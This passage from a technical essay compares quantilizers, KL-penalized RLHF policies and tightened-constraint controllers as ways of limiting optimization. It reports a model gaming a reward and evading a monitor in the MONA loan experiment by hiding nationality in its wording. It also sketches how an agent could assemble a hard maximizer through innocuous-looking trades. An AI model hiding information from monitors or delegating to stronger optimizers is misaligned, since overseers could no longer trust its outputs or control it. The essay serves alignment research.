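| Hard maximizer | 100% | 1,000 |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so its risk of disaster stays at 1% whether the score overrates the disaster slightly or enormously. The KL-regularized policy's risk depends on the size of the error. It is lower than the quantilizer's while the gap stays below about 2.3*β*, but grows quickly beyond that. A fixed penalty therefore puts no uniform cap on the density ratio, and any action with nonzero base probability can become almost certain if the score overrates it enough. If the scores are bounded,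 with the highest and lowest possible scores differing by *R*, the density ratio cannot exceed *e*^(*R*/*β*), which is 148 for a range of 5*β* and about 22,000 for 10*β*.

The KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability ratio for one action is large. At a gap of 5*β* the policy diverges from the base distribution by only 0.51 nats. The 10% quantilizer diverges by log 10, or 2.30 nats, yet its risk of disaster is about thirteen times lower than the policy's. A policy that maximizes the score while diverging by at most 2.30 nats would take the disastrous action 43% of the time.

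Making a disastrous action rarer under the base distribution reduces the risk from a quantilizer much more than the risk from a KL-regularized policy. If the action's base probability were one in a million, the 10% quantilizer would take it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. A policy with the same KL budget could still take it with a probability of about 20%.

### Where the base distribution comes from

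Human behaviour is the most direct source for a quantilizer's base distribution. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them, and gives the example of an AI system tasked with curing cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by causing more deaths from another terminal illness. This might score as a success, but people would hardly ever do it, so a quantilizer based on human actions would be unlikely to do it either.

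In practice, designers have recordings of behaviour, not the full distribution. Carey built quantilizers for simple simulated tasks by ranking human demonstrations and training a neural network to imitate the best fraction. One task had 901 demonstrations, all by the experimenter, so the top 1% would contain only nine. The network also imitates demonstrations imperfectly. The 1/*q* bound applies to the exact quantilizer, so it can fail under these approximations.

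A generative model, such as a language model, makes sampling easier. The designer can draw 1,000 candidate actions from it, rank them and choose one of the top 100 at random. This takes a lot of computation when *q* is small, since a quantilizer that keeps one action in a million needs millions of candidates.

Neither method checks whether the base distribution can be trusted. If the base distribution gives a harmful action a 5% probability and the score favours that action, a 10% quantilizer can take it half of the time. Limiting the base distribution to well-tested actions reduces this risk but also excludes better actions that nobody has tried. The choice of base distribution also affects a KL-regularized policy, because *π*\* multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends only on the score.

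### KL penalties in language-model training

Most KL-regularized policies today are language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly under the reward model. Each response is an action, and the base distribution is a reference model, often a copy of the language model from before this stage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty is used because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

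The penalty is easy to estimate. A language model writes a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the training program adds up the differences between the two models' log probabilities for each token. The program cannot compute *π*\* directly because there are too many possible responses. Instead, it samples responses and gradually adjusts the model towards *π*\*, and training may stop well short of it.

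The code for the penalty may not push the model in the direction the formula intends. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of coding the penalty. One places the log-ratio directly in the training loss. Its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model, averages zero, so it adds noise without holding the policy near the reference. In the paper's experiments, training with this version either resembled training without a penalty or became unstable. The paper also reports that the version popularized by GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, trained stably but does not follow the gradient of the intended objective. A training recipe that lists a value for *β* may therefore restrict the model less than the formula suggests.

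Since 2025, whether developers keep the KL term has depended largely on the type of reward. Developers often train reasoning models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe for such training, drops the KL term as unnecessary because a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, citing the tendency of policies to exploit reward models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, calls removing the KL term common practice and reports no over-optimization or instability from doing so. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model.

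Other recipes have kept the penalty, often to stabilize training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) retains it for long training runs and credits it with preserving variety in the model's responses and reducing overfitting to spurious rewards. Shah and colleagues found that it can stabilize training on responses from outdated versions of the model. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse over training when the reward came only at the end of a task. But when *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards derived from the model's own confidence, a penalty with *β* = 0.005 delayed the collapse of training without preventing it.

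The KL penalty therefore remains standard in RLHF, where the score is a learned estimate of what people want, but is optional in training with verifiable rewards. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert also notes that the two settings have different best practices.

Even when training includes the penalty, the reference may not be a trusted distribution. *Target Policy Optimization* measures divergence from a recent snapshot of the policy, since its experiments start from scratch and have no separate reference model. *Scaling Up RL* periodically resets the reference, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and progress slows. If training reaches *π*\* exactly and the developer then makes *π*\* the new reference, another round multiplies each probability by *e*^(*S*/*β*) again. The result is proportional to *D*(*a*)*e*^(2*S*/*β*), as if *β* had been half as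 large from the start. In the example with 1,000 actions and a gap of 5*β*, one reset would raise the probability of disaster from 13% to 96%.

*DAPO* limits policy changes by clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% relative to the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Clipping slows change between batches but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. Twenty successive increases of 28% would make an initially rare token about 140 times as likely.

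The penalty also lets a policy drop much of the reference model's behaviour. A policy that kept only a tenth of that behaviour, measured by probability, would have a divergence of just 2.30 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that, in training, raising *β* sharply reduced the divergence but was much less effective at keeping the model from abandoning types of response that the reference would give. The model could collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses and incur only a small penalty, provided the reference model already produced them.

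### The cost in performance

A quantilizer gives up the difference in score between the best action and the average of the top fraction. Suppose scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The base distribution averages 0.5, a 10% quantilizer 0.95 and a 1% quantilizer 0.995. Moving from 10% to 1% gains only 0.045 in score but multiplies the bound on hidden harm by ten.

Carey combines the two effects in a guarantee. If an action's true value is its score minus a hidden cost, and this cost averages at most *k* under the base distribution, then

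$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{true value}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[S] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

With evenly spread scores and *k* = 0.01, the guaranteed value is 0.49 for pure imitation, 0.85 for a 10% quantilizer and slightly below zero for a 1% quantilizer. The guarantee is highest, about 0.86, at *q* ≈ 0.14. A designer therefore doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are, but does need some idea of their average size to choose *q* well.

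If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 10% quantilizer averages 1.75 standard deviations above the base distribution's mean. A KL-regularized policy with the same divergence of 2.30 nats averages 2.15 standard deviations above. The KL-regularized policy scores higher because it can concentrate on the very best actions, which is also why it took the disastrous action so often. For a given cap on the density ratio, however, no policy has a higher average score than the quantilizer.

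The cap is a disadvantage when the score is right. If the top action among the 1,000 were a medical breakthrough instead of a disaster, the 10% quantilizer would choose it only 1% of the time, while a KL-regularized policy with a gap of 10*β* would choose it 96% of the time.

For normally distributed scores, the best KL-regularized policy gains √(2·KL) standard deviations, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite a similar finding from real RLHF training, where reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. They note that their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain this relationship.

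How much the penalty reduces measured performance depends on the task and on how long training lasts. When Shah and colleagues trained two language models on mathematics problems, smaller values of *β* led to better results with both stable versions of the penalty. *APO* (2025) trained a model to reason about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and was ahead on a reasoning test at most steps, but its performance later declined. The model trained with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks.

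## By which tests would constraint tightening count as mild optimization?

Mild optimization has no agreed formal definition, so whether constraint tightening counts depends on which property makes a method mild. That property could be the mathematical form of the choice, the amount of selection behind it, or the pressure the agent puts on flawed safeguards. It could also be whether the agent stays mild when it can build or call other optimizers.

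### Maximizing inside a set

The best argument from form rests on a theorem about quantilizers. Jessica Taylor showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies with a low enough cost, as MIRI reports. Her post on the result dates from September 2015, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry. A policy *P* counts as low-cost if, for every cost function *c* that is never negative,

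$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] \le \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[c],$$

where *D* is the base distribution. The 1/*q* bound already shows that a *q*-quantilizer meets this condition. The theorem adds that no other policy meeting it has a higher expected score.

The proof first replaces the infinitely many conditions by one for each action. Take a cost that is 1 for a single action *a* and 0 for all the others. Its expected value is *P*(*a*) under the policy and *D*(*a*) under the base distribution, so the condition becomes *P*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Conversely, if this holds for every action, multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding up gives the condition for any cost. The policy may therefore be any member of

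$$\mathcal{C}_q = \{P : P(a)\le D(a)/q \text{ for every } a\}.$$

The member with the highest expected score gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Otherwise, moving probability from a worse action to a better one would raise the expected score. The caps of the actions in the top fraction *q* add up to one, so the policy gives each of these actions its full cap and all others zero probability, which makes it the *q*-quantilizer.

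A tightened controller solves a problem of the same form:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{C}} \;\mathbb{E}_P[S].$$

For the controller, the set 𝒞 contains every distribution that puts all its probability on plans in the tightened feasible set *F*, so the maximum is the best plan in *F*. The controller and the quantilizer both optimize fully inside a set, and both tend to use up what the set allows. The chance-constrained tank runs at its full 5% risk, and the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its threshold by the full 1/*q*. If a quantilizer is mild, then constraint tightening can't be ruled out just because it maximizes under a constraint.

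However, this argument applies to every agent. Any policy maximizes the score within the set that contains only that policy, and an unrestricted maximizer does so within the set of all policies. A test that every agent passes cannot identify the mild ones, so the test has to depend on the kind of set.

The controller checks each plan separately by running it through a world model. Membership in 𝒞<sub>q</sub> depends instead on how a policy's probabilities compare with those of the base distribution, so checking it requires no prediction of what the actions will do. A hard maximizer may choose any plan in *F*, so every plan in *F* has to be acceptable. Quantilization, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, lets a designer specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it. For example, a set of 1,000 actions that includes one disastrous action may be good enough as the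 base distribution for a 10% quantilizer, but it would be dangerous as the feasible set for a hard maximizer.

Constraint tightening is the extreme case of quantilization in which the cap on each plan's probability restricts nothing. Suppose that *F* contains 910 plans, the base distribution is uniform over them, and *q* is 1/910. The cap is then 1, so the quantilizer always takes the best plan in *F*, as constraint tightening does. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but it only limits expected harm to 910 times that of a plan chosen at random from *F*.

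The quantilizer also resembles a min-max controller. If an adversary sees the policy and then chooses the hidden costs, subject to an average of at most *k* under the base distribution, it does the most damage by putting all the cost on an action with the highest density ratio. The expected cost is then *k* times that ratio. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a quantilizer for some *q*, so maximizing against a worst case is also compatible with mildness.

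### Two measures of selection

A more direct test is to measure how strongly a method selects. In a 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Dividing the total number of outcomes *N* by this count and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the optimization power in bits:

$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{N}{\#\{y : S(y)\ge S(x)\}}.$$

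Here the score ranks the plans, and each plan stands for its outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and a margin excludes the 90 with the highest scores. The best permitted plan ranks 91st, which is 3.5 bits of optimization, compared with 10 bits without the constraint. By this measure, tightening reduces optimization a great deal and makes the controller milder than a 10% quantilizer, which draws from the top 100 plans and averages 4.7 bits.

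The KL divergence from a uniform base distribution over 1,000 plans gives the opposite ranking. A policy that always takes the same plan diverges by log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, wherever that plan ranks. A 10% quantilizer diverges by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

| Policy over 1,000 plans | Rank of the result (average bits) | Divergence from the base (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.4 | 0 |
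| 10% quantilizer | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 1% quantilizer | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Hard maximizer, 90 best plans excluded | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Hard maximizer, no constraint | 10.0 | 10.0 |

One argument for the rank measure is that some errors get worse as the score rises. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the failures under Goodhart's law tend to appear at increasing levels of optimization, with the optimizer's curse early, extremal failures later, and adversarial failures, in which some agent manipulates the score, last. A controller that cannot get past the 91st plan may stay below the levels at which the worst failures begin.

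The earlier example of 1,000 worthless options supports this. A hard maximizer overestimated its choice by 3.24 standard deviations on average. If a rule excluded the 90 options with the highest estimates, its overestimate would fall to about 1.34, less than the 1.75 for a 10% quantilizer.

But control engineers exclude plans because the predicted temperature or level comes too close to a limit, not because the plans score well. If the 90 plans are excluded for reasons unrelated to the estimation errors, the best of the remaining 910 is still overestimated by 3.21 standard deviations. Tightening therefore lowers the chosen plan's rank among all plans only to the extent that the limit excludes high-scoring ones. Among the permitted plans alone, the controller's choice always ranks first, which with 910 plans is 9.8 bits of optimization.

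Divergence depends on the base distribution *D*. For a policy that always takes plan *a*, it equals log₂(1/*D*(*a*)). If *D* describes what human operators would choose, the divergence is 1 bit for a plan they would choose half the time and about 20 bits for one they would choose once in a million times. A tightened controller may happen to choose an ordinary plan, but its constraints don't favor ordinary plans.

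Shrinking the feasible set is also a weak way to limit selection when there are many plans. If the laser controller could set its power in increments of 0.1 watts, it would have about 330 billion five-step plans, and picking one would take 38 bits of selection. A margin that excluded 99.9% of them would remove 10 bits and leave 28. A 10% quantilizer diverges from its base distribution by 3.3 bits, however many plans there are.

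Neither measure includes the work of searching. Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that it leaves out the number of trials, and one commenter later distinguished power, which an observer can see in the results, from effort or "pressure", which depends on the search method. Tightening changes effort little, since the controller searches the permitted plans as thoroughly as before. Researchers later listed the properties they wanted in a measure of optimization and found that no measure could have them all, so a better formula is unlikely to resolve the disagreement between rank and divergence.

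Divergence is more relevant than rank to protection against unknown harms, but it is only an average. The 1/*q* guarantee comes from the cap on the density ratio, and a controller that always takes one plan exceeds any such cap unless that plan was already common. Rank gives no comparable guarantee, because a plan ranked 91st can be as harmful as the one ranked first.

### A maximizer with only a few bits

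One objection to quantilizers is that a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2ⁿ uses only *n* bits of selection, so it may be nothing more than a hard maximizer with a small feasible set. On this view, it performs about as well on any goal as a hard maximizer restricted to strategies it can describe in *n* bits. That would put it in the same class as a controller with tightened constraints.

Suppose the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, as though each were a computer program written by coin tosses. Any particular *n*-bit program then has a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ. A quantilizer that samples from a top fraction of that size does at least as well as the best *n*-bit program.

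The argument in the other direction uses a fixed list of pseudorandom samples from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ entries is in the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first such entry should appear after roughly 2ⁿ positions. Stating its position takes about *n* bits, and specifying the list takes a constant number more. A hard maximizer with that many bits can therefore match the quantilizer. According to the objection, this means that quantilizing amounts to restricting an AI system's output, a method of control that MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

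Hard maximization in a small set can be mild if the set is a random sample from a trusted distribution. For example, an agent that draws ten actions at random from the base distribution *D* and takes the one with the highest score is a hard maximizer over a feasible set of ten. It can take action *a* only if *a* is among the ten draws, which has a probability of at most 10 × *D*(*a*). The agent therefore obeys the same cap as a 10% quantilizer, and the same bound on every hidden cost.

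Constraint tightening doesn't produce such a sample. The tightened set contains every plan that passes the model's check, including plans that people would almost never choose. If a rare plan passes the check and scores highest, the controller takes it with certainty.

The argument is weaker as an objection to quantilizers. It covers only how well the two agents score and leaves out hidden costs, which are the reason for quantilizing. It also replaces trusted behaviour with short descriptions. "Build a hard maximizer" might be a short program, although few people would do it when given an ordinary task. The constants also matter. If describing the list takes 30 bits, the equivalence is off by a factor of about a billion in *q*, which makes it meaningless for a 10% quantilizer. The argument is strongest when *q* is tiny, but the quantilizer is then already close to a hard maximizer.

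### Pressure on a flawed safeguard

Yudkowsky wanted mild optimization partly to protect imperfect safety measures from a strong search. One such measure is a penalty on an agent's side effects, or impact. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. The method rewards an agent for completing its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Turner hopes that an agent still able to pursue many other goals could pursue the right one after its designers corrected a mistake. The method led to conservative behaviour in small grid worlds, even when he generated the other goals at random, and it also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

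The objective of such an agent is roughly *S*(*x*) − *λI*(*x*), where *I* is the measured impact. An agent that optimizes this as hard as it can will keep looking for plans with a slightly lower *I*, long after the impact is low enough for any practical purpose. This pushes it towards any loophole in the measure, whereas a mild agent would settle for a plan with reasonably low impact. An agent can therefore have low impact without being mild.

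The argument applies only partly to constraints. A hard limit is gentler than a penalty in that it doesn't reward doing better than required. For the laser controller, predicted peaks of 770 K and 780 K both satisfy the 787 K bound, so the constraint creates no incentive to keep lowering the prediction once it is within the bound.

The pressure returns when the best plan lies at the limit. Suppose that the constraint is *g*(*x*) ≤ −*t*, where *t* is the margin. Under standard smoothness conditions, the best permitted plan satisfies the same first-order condition as a maximum of

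$$S(x) - \lambda\, g(x),$$

where the multiplier *λ* is the score that the controller would gain per unit of margin removed. If the constraint has no influence on the choice, *λ* is zero and a flaw in the constraint brings no gain. If the constraint does bind, a plan for which the model underestimates *g* by a small amount *δ* gains a score of about *λδ*. Take a reactor in which each extra kelvin is worth 2 units of output. If the model underestimates the temperature under an unusual feeding schedule by 5 K, the schedule gets an unearned advantage of about 10 units, and a thorough search will favour it.

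A larger margin can increase the incentive to exploit an error in the constraint. Suppose the ideal water height in the tank is 1.2, and the score falls with the square of the distance from it. At a limit of 1, raising the limit slightly would gain 0.4 units of score per unit of height. At the tightened limit of 0.8, it would gain twice as much, 0.8 units.

With constraint tightening, errors within the assumed disturbance set cannot cause a violation because the margin is large enough to absorb them, but the optimizer still searches for the best plan the tightened constraints allow. A quantilizer optimizes less strongly, which makes it less likely to exploit flaws in general, including those nobody has thought of.

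An experiment with a language model shows how an optimizer can satisfy a safeguard and still defeat its purpose. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a model process artificial loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A second model checked the text and penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

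After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's penalty was less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its decisions still depended on nationality, which it conveyed through the tone of the text. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances more negatively for the English applicant than for the Welsh one.

The penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information in its wording. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that strong optimization can get around a check more than it supports the claim that the check itself causes a model to evade it.

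### Whether the agent stays mild

An agent is reflectively stable if, given the option to change how it makes decisions or hand them to another system, it would do neither. Mild optimization needs this property because an agent without it could hand its work to a hard maximizer.

A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score clears a threshold, fails this test. Remaining a satisficer and building a maximizer both clear the threshold, and the satisficer's decision rule favours neither.

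A quantilizer does somewhat better. MIRI explains that it will avoid delegating to a maximizer, even when that would maximize its expected score, if delegation is "bizarre" under its base distribution. Its stability depends on how people ordinarily behave, and it weakens if they routinely hand such tasks to powerful optimization programs.

A series of decisions is harder to control than a single one. Imagine an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. Unknown to its designers, another computer records a 1 for every sale and a 0 for every purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. By selling at the right moments, the system could write the code of a hard maximizer. The complete sequence would have a base probability of one in 2^1,000,000, but no single choice would be more than twice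 as likely as under the base distribution. A rule that only limits the density ratio of each trade would therefore permit the whole sequence. Quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome.

A constrained maximizer is in the weakest position in principle. A satisficer is indifferent to delegation, but a constrained maximizer will prefer a plan that delegates whenever that plan is permitted and has a higher predicted score, however small the margin.

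Many controllers are stable because their actions are so limited. The laser controller, for example, can't build another optimizer with any sequence of power settings. A constraint on outcomes can also cover what a delegate does. If a controller must keep a plant below 787 K, it may not hand the plant to a program that it expects to overheat it. For a more general agent, this protection depends on predicting what a more capable optimizer would do, which is difficult. Forbidding optimizers outright is no easier, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, so anyone writing the rule would have to define which optimizers it covers.

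Mildness may also do less than expected to prevent an agent from seeking power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that an agent can tend to seek power without being a maximizer. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once by moving towards a ghost, or survive and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes, and a maximizer survives under four of them. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two times out of three. The theorem covers any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. A quantilizer's score is such a setting, so a quantilizer could have the same tendency wherever its base distribution allows it.

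### How researchers classify the methods

Published classifications offer some support for a broad definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), uses the heading "limited optimization" for designs that limit the amount or type of optimization a system performs in use. It places satisficers and quantilizers under a limited amount of optimization. Under limited certainty, it discusses robust training criteria such as minimax regret, which makes an agent behave as though an adversary will pick the world in which it could improve the most. It also includes training with a short planning horizon, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on the loan applications.

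By this classification, min-max control could reasonably count as limited optimization, since it too plans for an adversary's choice. The case for tube MPC is weaker because its objective remains nominal. The ideas closest to tube MPC appear elsewhere in the same paper. Confining a system to well-defined tasks and resources comes under "bounded autonomy", and "shields" that verify the safety of an AI system's actions are among the measures against unintended mistakes. The DeepMind researchers thus seem to regard limiting what a system may do as different from limiting how hard it optimizes.

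They expect satisficers and quantilizers to lose too much performance to be worth using, because both restrict all of the agent's planning. They add that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier AI systems, with the notable exception of short-horizon training. LessWrong similarly describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Constraints with nothing to maximize

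Another group of researchers uses constraints to avoid maximization altogether. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration set, in place of a score. Suppose that the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. With *o* oranges, *a* apples and a total cost of *c*, the aspiration set is

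$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a\ge 0,\;\; c\le o+a=10\}.$$

The agent has to make the expected totals fall within this set. Spending even less earns it nothing.

At each step, the agent selects several candidate actions and works out what each could still achieve. It then chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals within the aspiration set, and passes a suitable aspiration on to the next step. For example, if the agent tracks a single quantity and aims for an expected total of 50, it would take an action that leads to 60 with 75% probability and one that leads to 20 with 25% probability.

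The method still uses optimization as a tool, although it has no overall score to maximize. For a single quantity, it calculates the policies with the highest and lowest possible totals to determine which aspirations are feasible. It also makes one freely chosen candidate as likely as the aspiration allows.

This freedom leaves room for other safety criteria, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding states from which the environment could become very disordered. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing such criteria outright, for much the same reason Yudkowsky gives for not minimizing impact. They suggest choosing actions with probabilities that fall exponentially as the combined criteria get worse. This has the form of a KL-regularized policy with a uniform base distribution. They also consider random choice among adequate actions a safety measure in itself, since a random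 action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

One special case of aspiration-based agents comes very close to stochastic MPC. The quantities that an aspiration set constrains can be indicators of events, so their expected values are probabilities. The set can then require each desired event to happen with probability at least *α* and each undesired event with probability at most *β*. These are chance constraints, and the agent relies on a world model to meet them, as a stochastic controller does. But a stochastic controller will take as much risk as the constraints allow if doing so improves its objective, while an aspiration-based agent has no score to improve by taking the extra risk.

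## What can a capable optimizer do to a tightened constraint when the model is wrong?

A tightened constraint depends on assumptions about the model's errors, and these can fail in several ways. The true error may exceed the disturbance set the engineer assumed. The constraint may be right while the objective is wrong. The engineer may have estimated the constraint from data, which makes each plan's apparent risk uncertain. A more capable optimizer makes some of these failures worse and doesn't affect others.

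### Errors within the disturbance set

The tube guarantee holds for every permitted plan, so a more thorough search cannot find one that violates it. In the tank example, a planned level of at most 0.8 keeps the real level at or below 1 for all shocks of up to 0.1, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the plan.

Many statistical guarantees are weaker than the tube guarantee. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) distinguishes pointwise from uniform guarantees for costs estimated from data. A pointwise guarantee makes it unlikely that the estimate is too low for a single plan fixed in advance, while a uniform guarantee makes it unlikely that the estimate is too low for any plan. Only the uniform guarantee limits the optimizer's curse, because an optimizer picks its plan after seeing the estimates. The tube guarantee is uniform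 and holds with certainty as long as the disturbances stay in the set, but it covers only the constraints, not the score.

### Errors outside the disturbance set

Suppose the tank's shocks can reach 0.15 instead of 0.1. The feedback can then keep the level only within 0.3 of the plan, since ½ × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.3. If the planned level is 0.8 and every shock pushes upwards by 0.15, the real level passes 1 at the second step and climbs towards 1.1.

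If the shocks are the same whatever the controller plans, any optimizer that reaches a planned level of 0.8 exposes the tank to the same overflow, however well it searches. A poor optimizer that stopped at 0.7 would have been safe by luck, and so would a controller whose score peaks at 0.5.

The controller's search matters when the model's error depends on the plan. Suppose the model assumes shocks of 0.1 at every speed, but fast pumping makes the water slosh and adds 0.05 to them. If the score rewards speed, the controller will pump fast and face shocks larger than the model assumes. If fast pumping uses expensive energy, the controller will pump more slowly and avoid the error by accident.

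When a limit restricts the controller's choice, plans that the model wrongly passes tend to have unusually high scores. Suppose one in 10,000 permitted plans is wrongly passed, and that any such plan outscores all the sound ones. A hard maximizer that compares 100 randomly drawn plans then has a 1% chance of choosing a wrongly passed one. The chance is 63% with 10,000 draws and above 99.99% with 100,000.

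### Planners that exploit learned world models

This problem is easy to observe in learned world models, because a neural network can be accurate on ordinary plans and badly wrong on unusual ones. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares planning against such a model to constructing an adversarial example, an input optimized to fool a neural network. The paper tests two planners on publicly released latent world models, which predict the future in a compressed representation. One planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution, keeps the few with the best scores, fits a new distribution to them and repeats.

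The paper measures how often the planner's final plan fails on problems that its best plan at some iteration of the search would have solved. In these failures, further optimization replaced a working plan with a failing one. The failure rates in the three settings were 52%, 16% and 7%. Clipping the actions to a fixed range, a simple way of shrinking the feasible set, lowered the first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%.

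In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the constraint from errors in the dynamics. Their planner, TierCEM, filters candidate plans through constraints in order of priority. If none of the remaining plans satisfies the next constraint, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least. In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a square workspace without touching a round obstacle. The researchers ran each version with five random seeds.

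| What the planner used | Closest distance to the goal | Smallest clearance from the obstacle | Smallest clearance from the workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constraints and dynamics | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Learned constraints | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Constraints learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact constraints with added noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact constraints, 80% speed error in the dynamics | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

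When its dynamics model was wrong, the planner reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five runs. It measured the distance to each limit exactly, but the path it followed differed from the safe one it had planned. When the constraint signals were poor, the planner stayed safe but never reached the goal.

A likely reason for the result with noisy constraints is that TierCEM scores a plan by its worst step. If the noise is independent at each of eight steps with a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest of the eight errors averages about −0.5, so most plans look more dangerous than they are. Selection should still favour plans that noise makes look safe, so noise in a constraint can make a planner's choices either too risky or too cautious, depending on how the planner combines the readings. Five runs in one simple environment cannot show which is more common.

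The same researchers also had a simulated robot push a T-shaped block past an obstacle while staying in a lane, with obstacle avoidance ranked above lane keeping. The planner violated the obstacle constraint in 0.5% of steps when it had the simulator's exact state, and in 10.4% when it used a learned world model and learned constraints. With the ranking reversed, lane violations fell from 10.3% with the exact state to 3.2% with the learned model and constraints. The two experiments also used different numbers of candidate plans, so the world model may not account for all of either change.

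### A wrong objective

Constraint tightening gives no protection against a wrong score when the choice is among permitted plans, because a wrong score can rank any of them first. If *V* is the true value of a plan and *F* the tightened feasible set, the only general assurance about the chosen plan *x*\* is

$$V(x^*) \ge \min_{x\in F} V(x).$$

The result can be as bad as the worst permitted plan. Tightening the constraint only removes plans, so it never makes that worst case worse, and it can improve it if the constraint restricts the harm itself. For example, a cap on the total dose of a drug limits the damage from a dosing program with the wrong goal. A margin for errors in predicted temperature provides no similar limit when the score for a laser design omits the strength of the parts.

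Tightening can even make an optimizer switch from a good plan to a bad one. Suppose the laser controller has two plans. Plan A scores 10, is truly worth 10, and has a predicted peak of 795 K. Plan B scores 9 and has a predicted peak of 780 K, but is truly worth only 1 because it produces weak parts. Under the original limit of 800 K, the controller chooses A. Tightening the limit to 787 K rules out A, so the controller chooses B. With other numbers, tightening could just as easily rule out the bad plan, because the size of the margin does not depend on errors in the score.

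### When the constraint comes from data

Engineers often have to estimate a plan's risk from samples, such as recorded disturbances or simulated runs. If a plan breaks its limit in more than 5% of runs, the probability that it gets through *N* independent runs without a violation is less than 0.95 to the power *N*, which falls below one in a million at *N* = 270. An engineer who fixes a plan in advance and sees no violation in 270 runs can therefore be very confident that its risk is at most 5%.

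The calculation changes when an optimizer chooses the plan after seeing the results. If a million unsafe plans each have a 5% risk and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 270 runs is about 62%. Riskier plans often score higher, so a hard maximizer may well choose an unsafe plan that passed by luck. For a finite list of *M* plans, we can correct for this by multiplying the chance that a single unsafe plan passes every run by *M*, and collecting enough samples to make the product small. Covering a million plans takes 539 samples, about twice as many as for a single plan.

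A controller that can set each input to any value in a range has infinitely many plans, so this method does not apply directly. Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach handles such problems when they are convex, meaning roughly that any average of two permitted plans is also permitted and the score has no false peaks. The engineer draws *N* random scenarios, each of which could be a sequence of disturbances over the horizon. The optimizer then finds the best plan that respects the limits in all of them. Campi and Garatti developed the theory further. In the form that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses, the rule for the number of samples is

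$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta + d\right).$$

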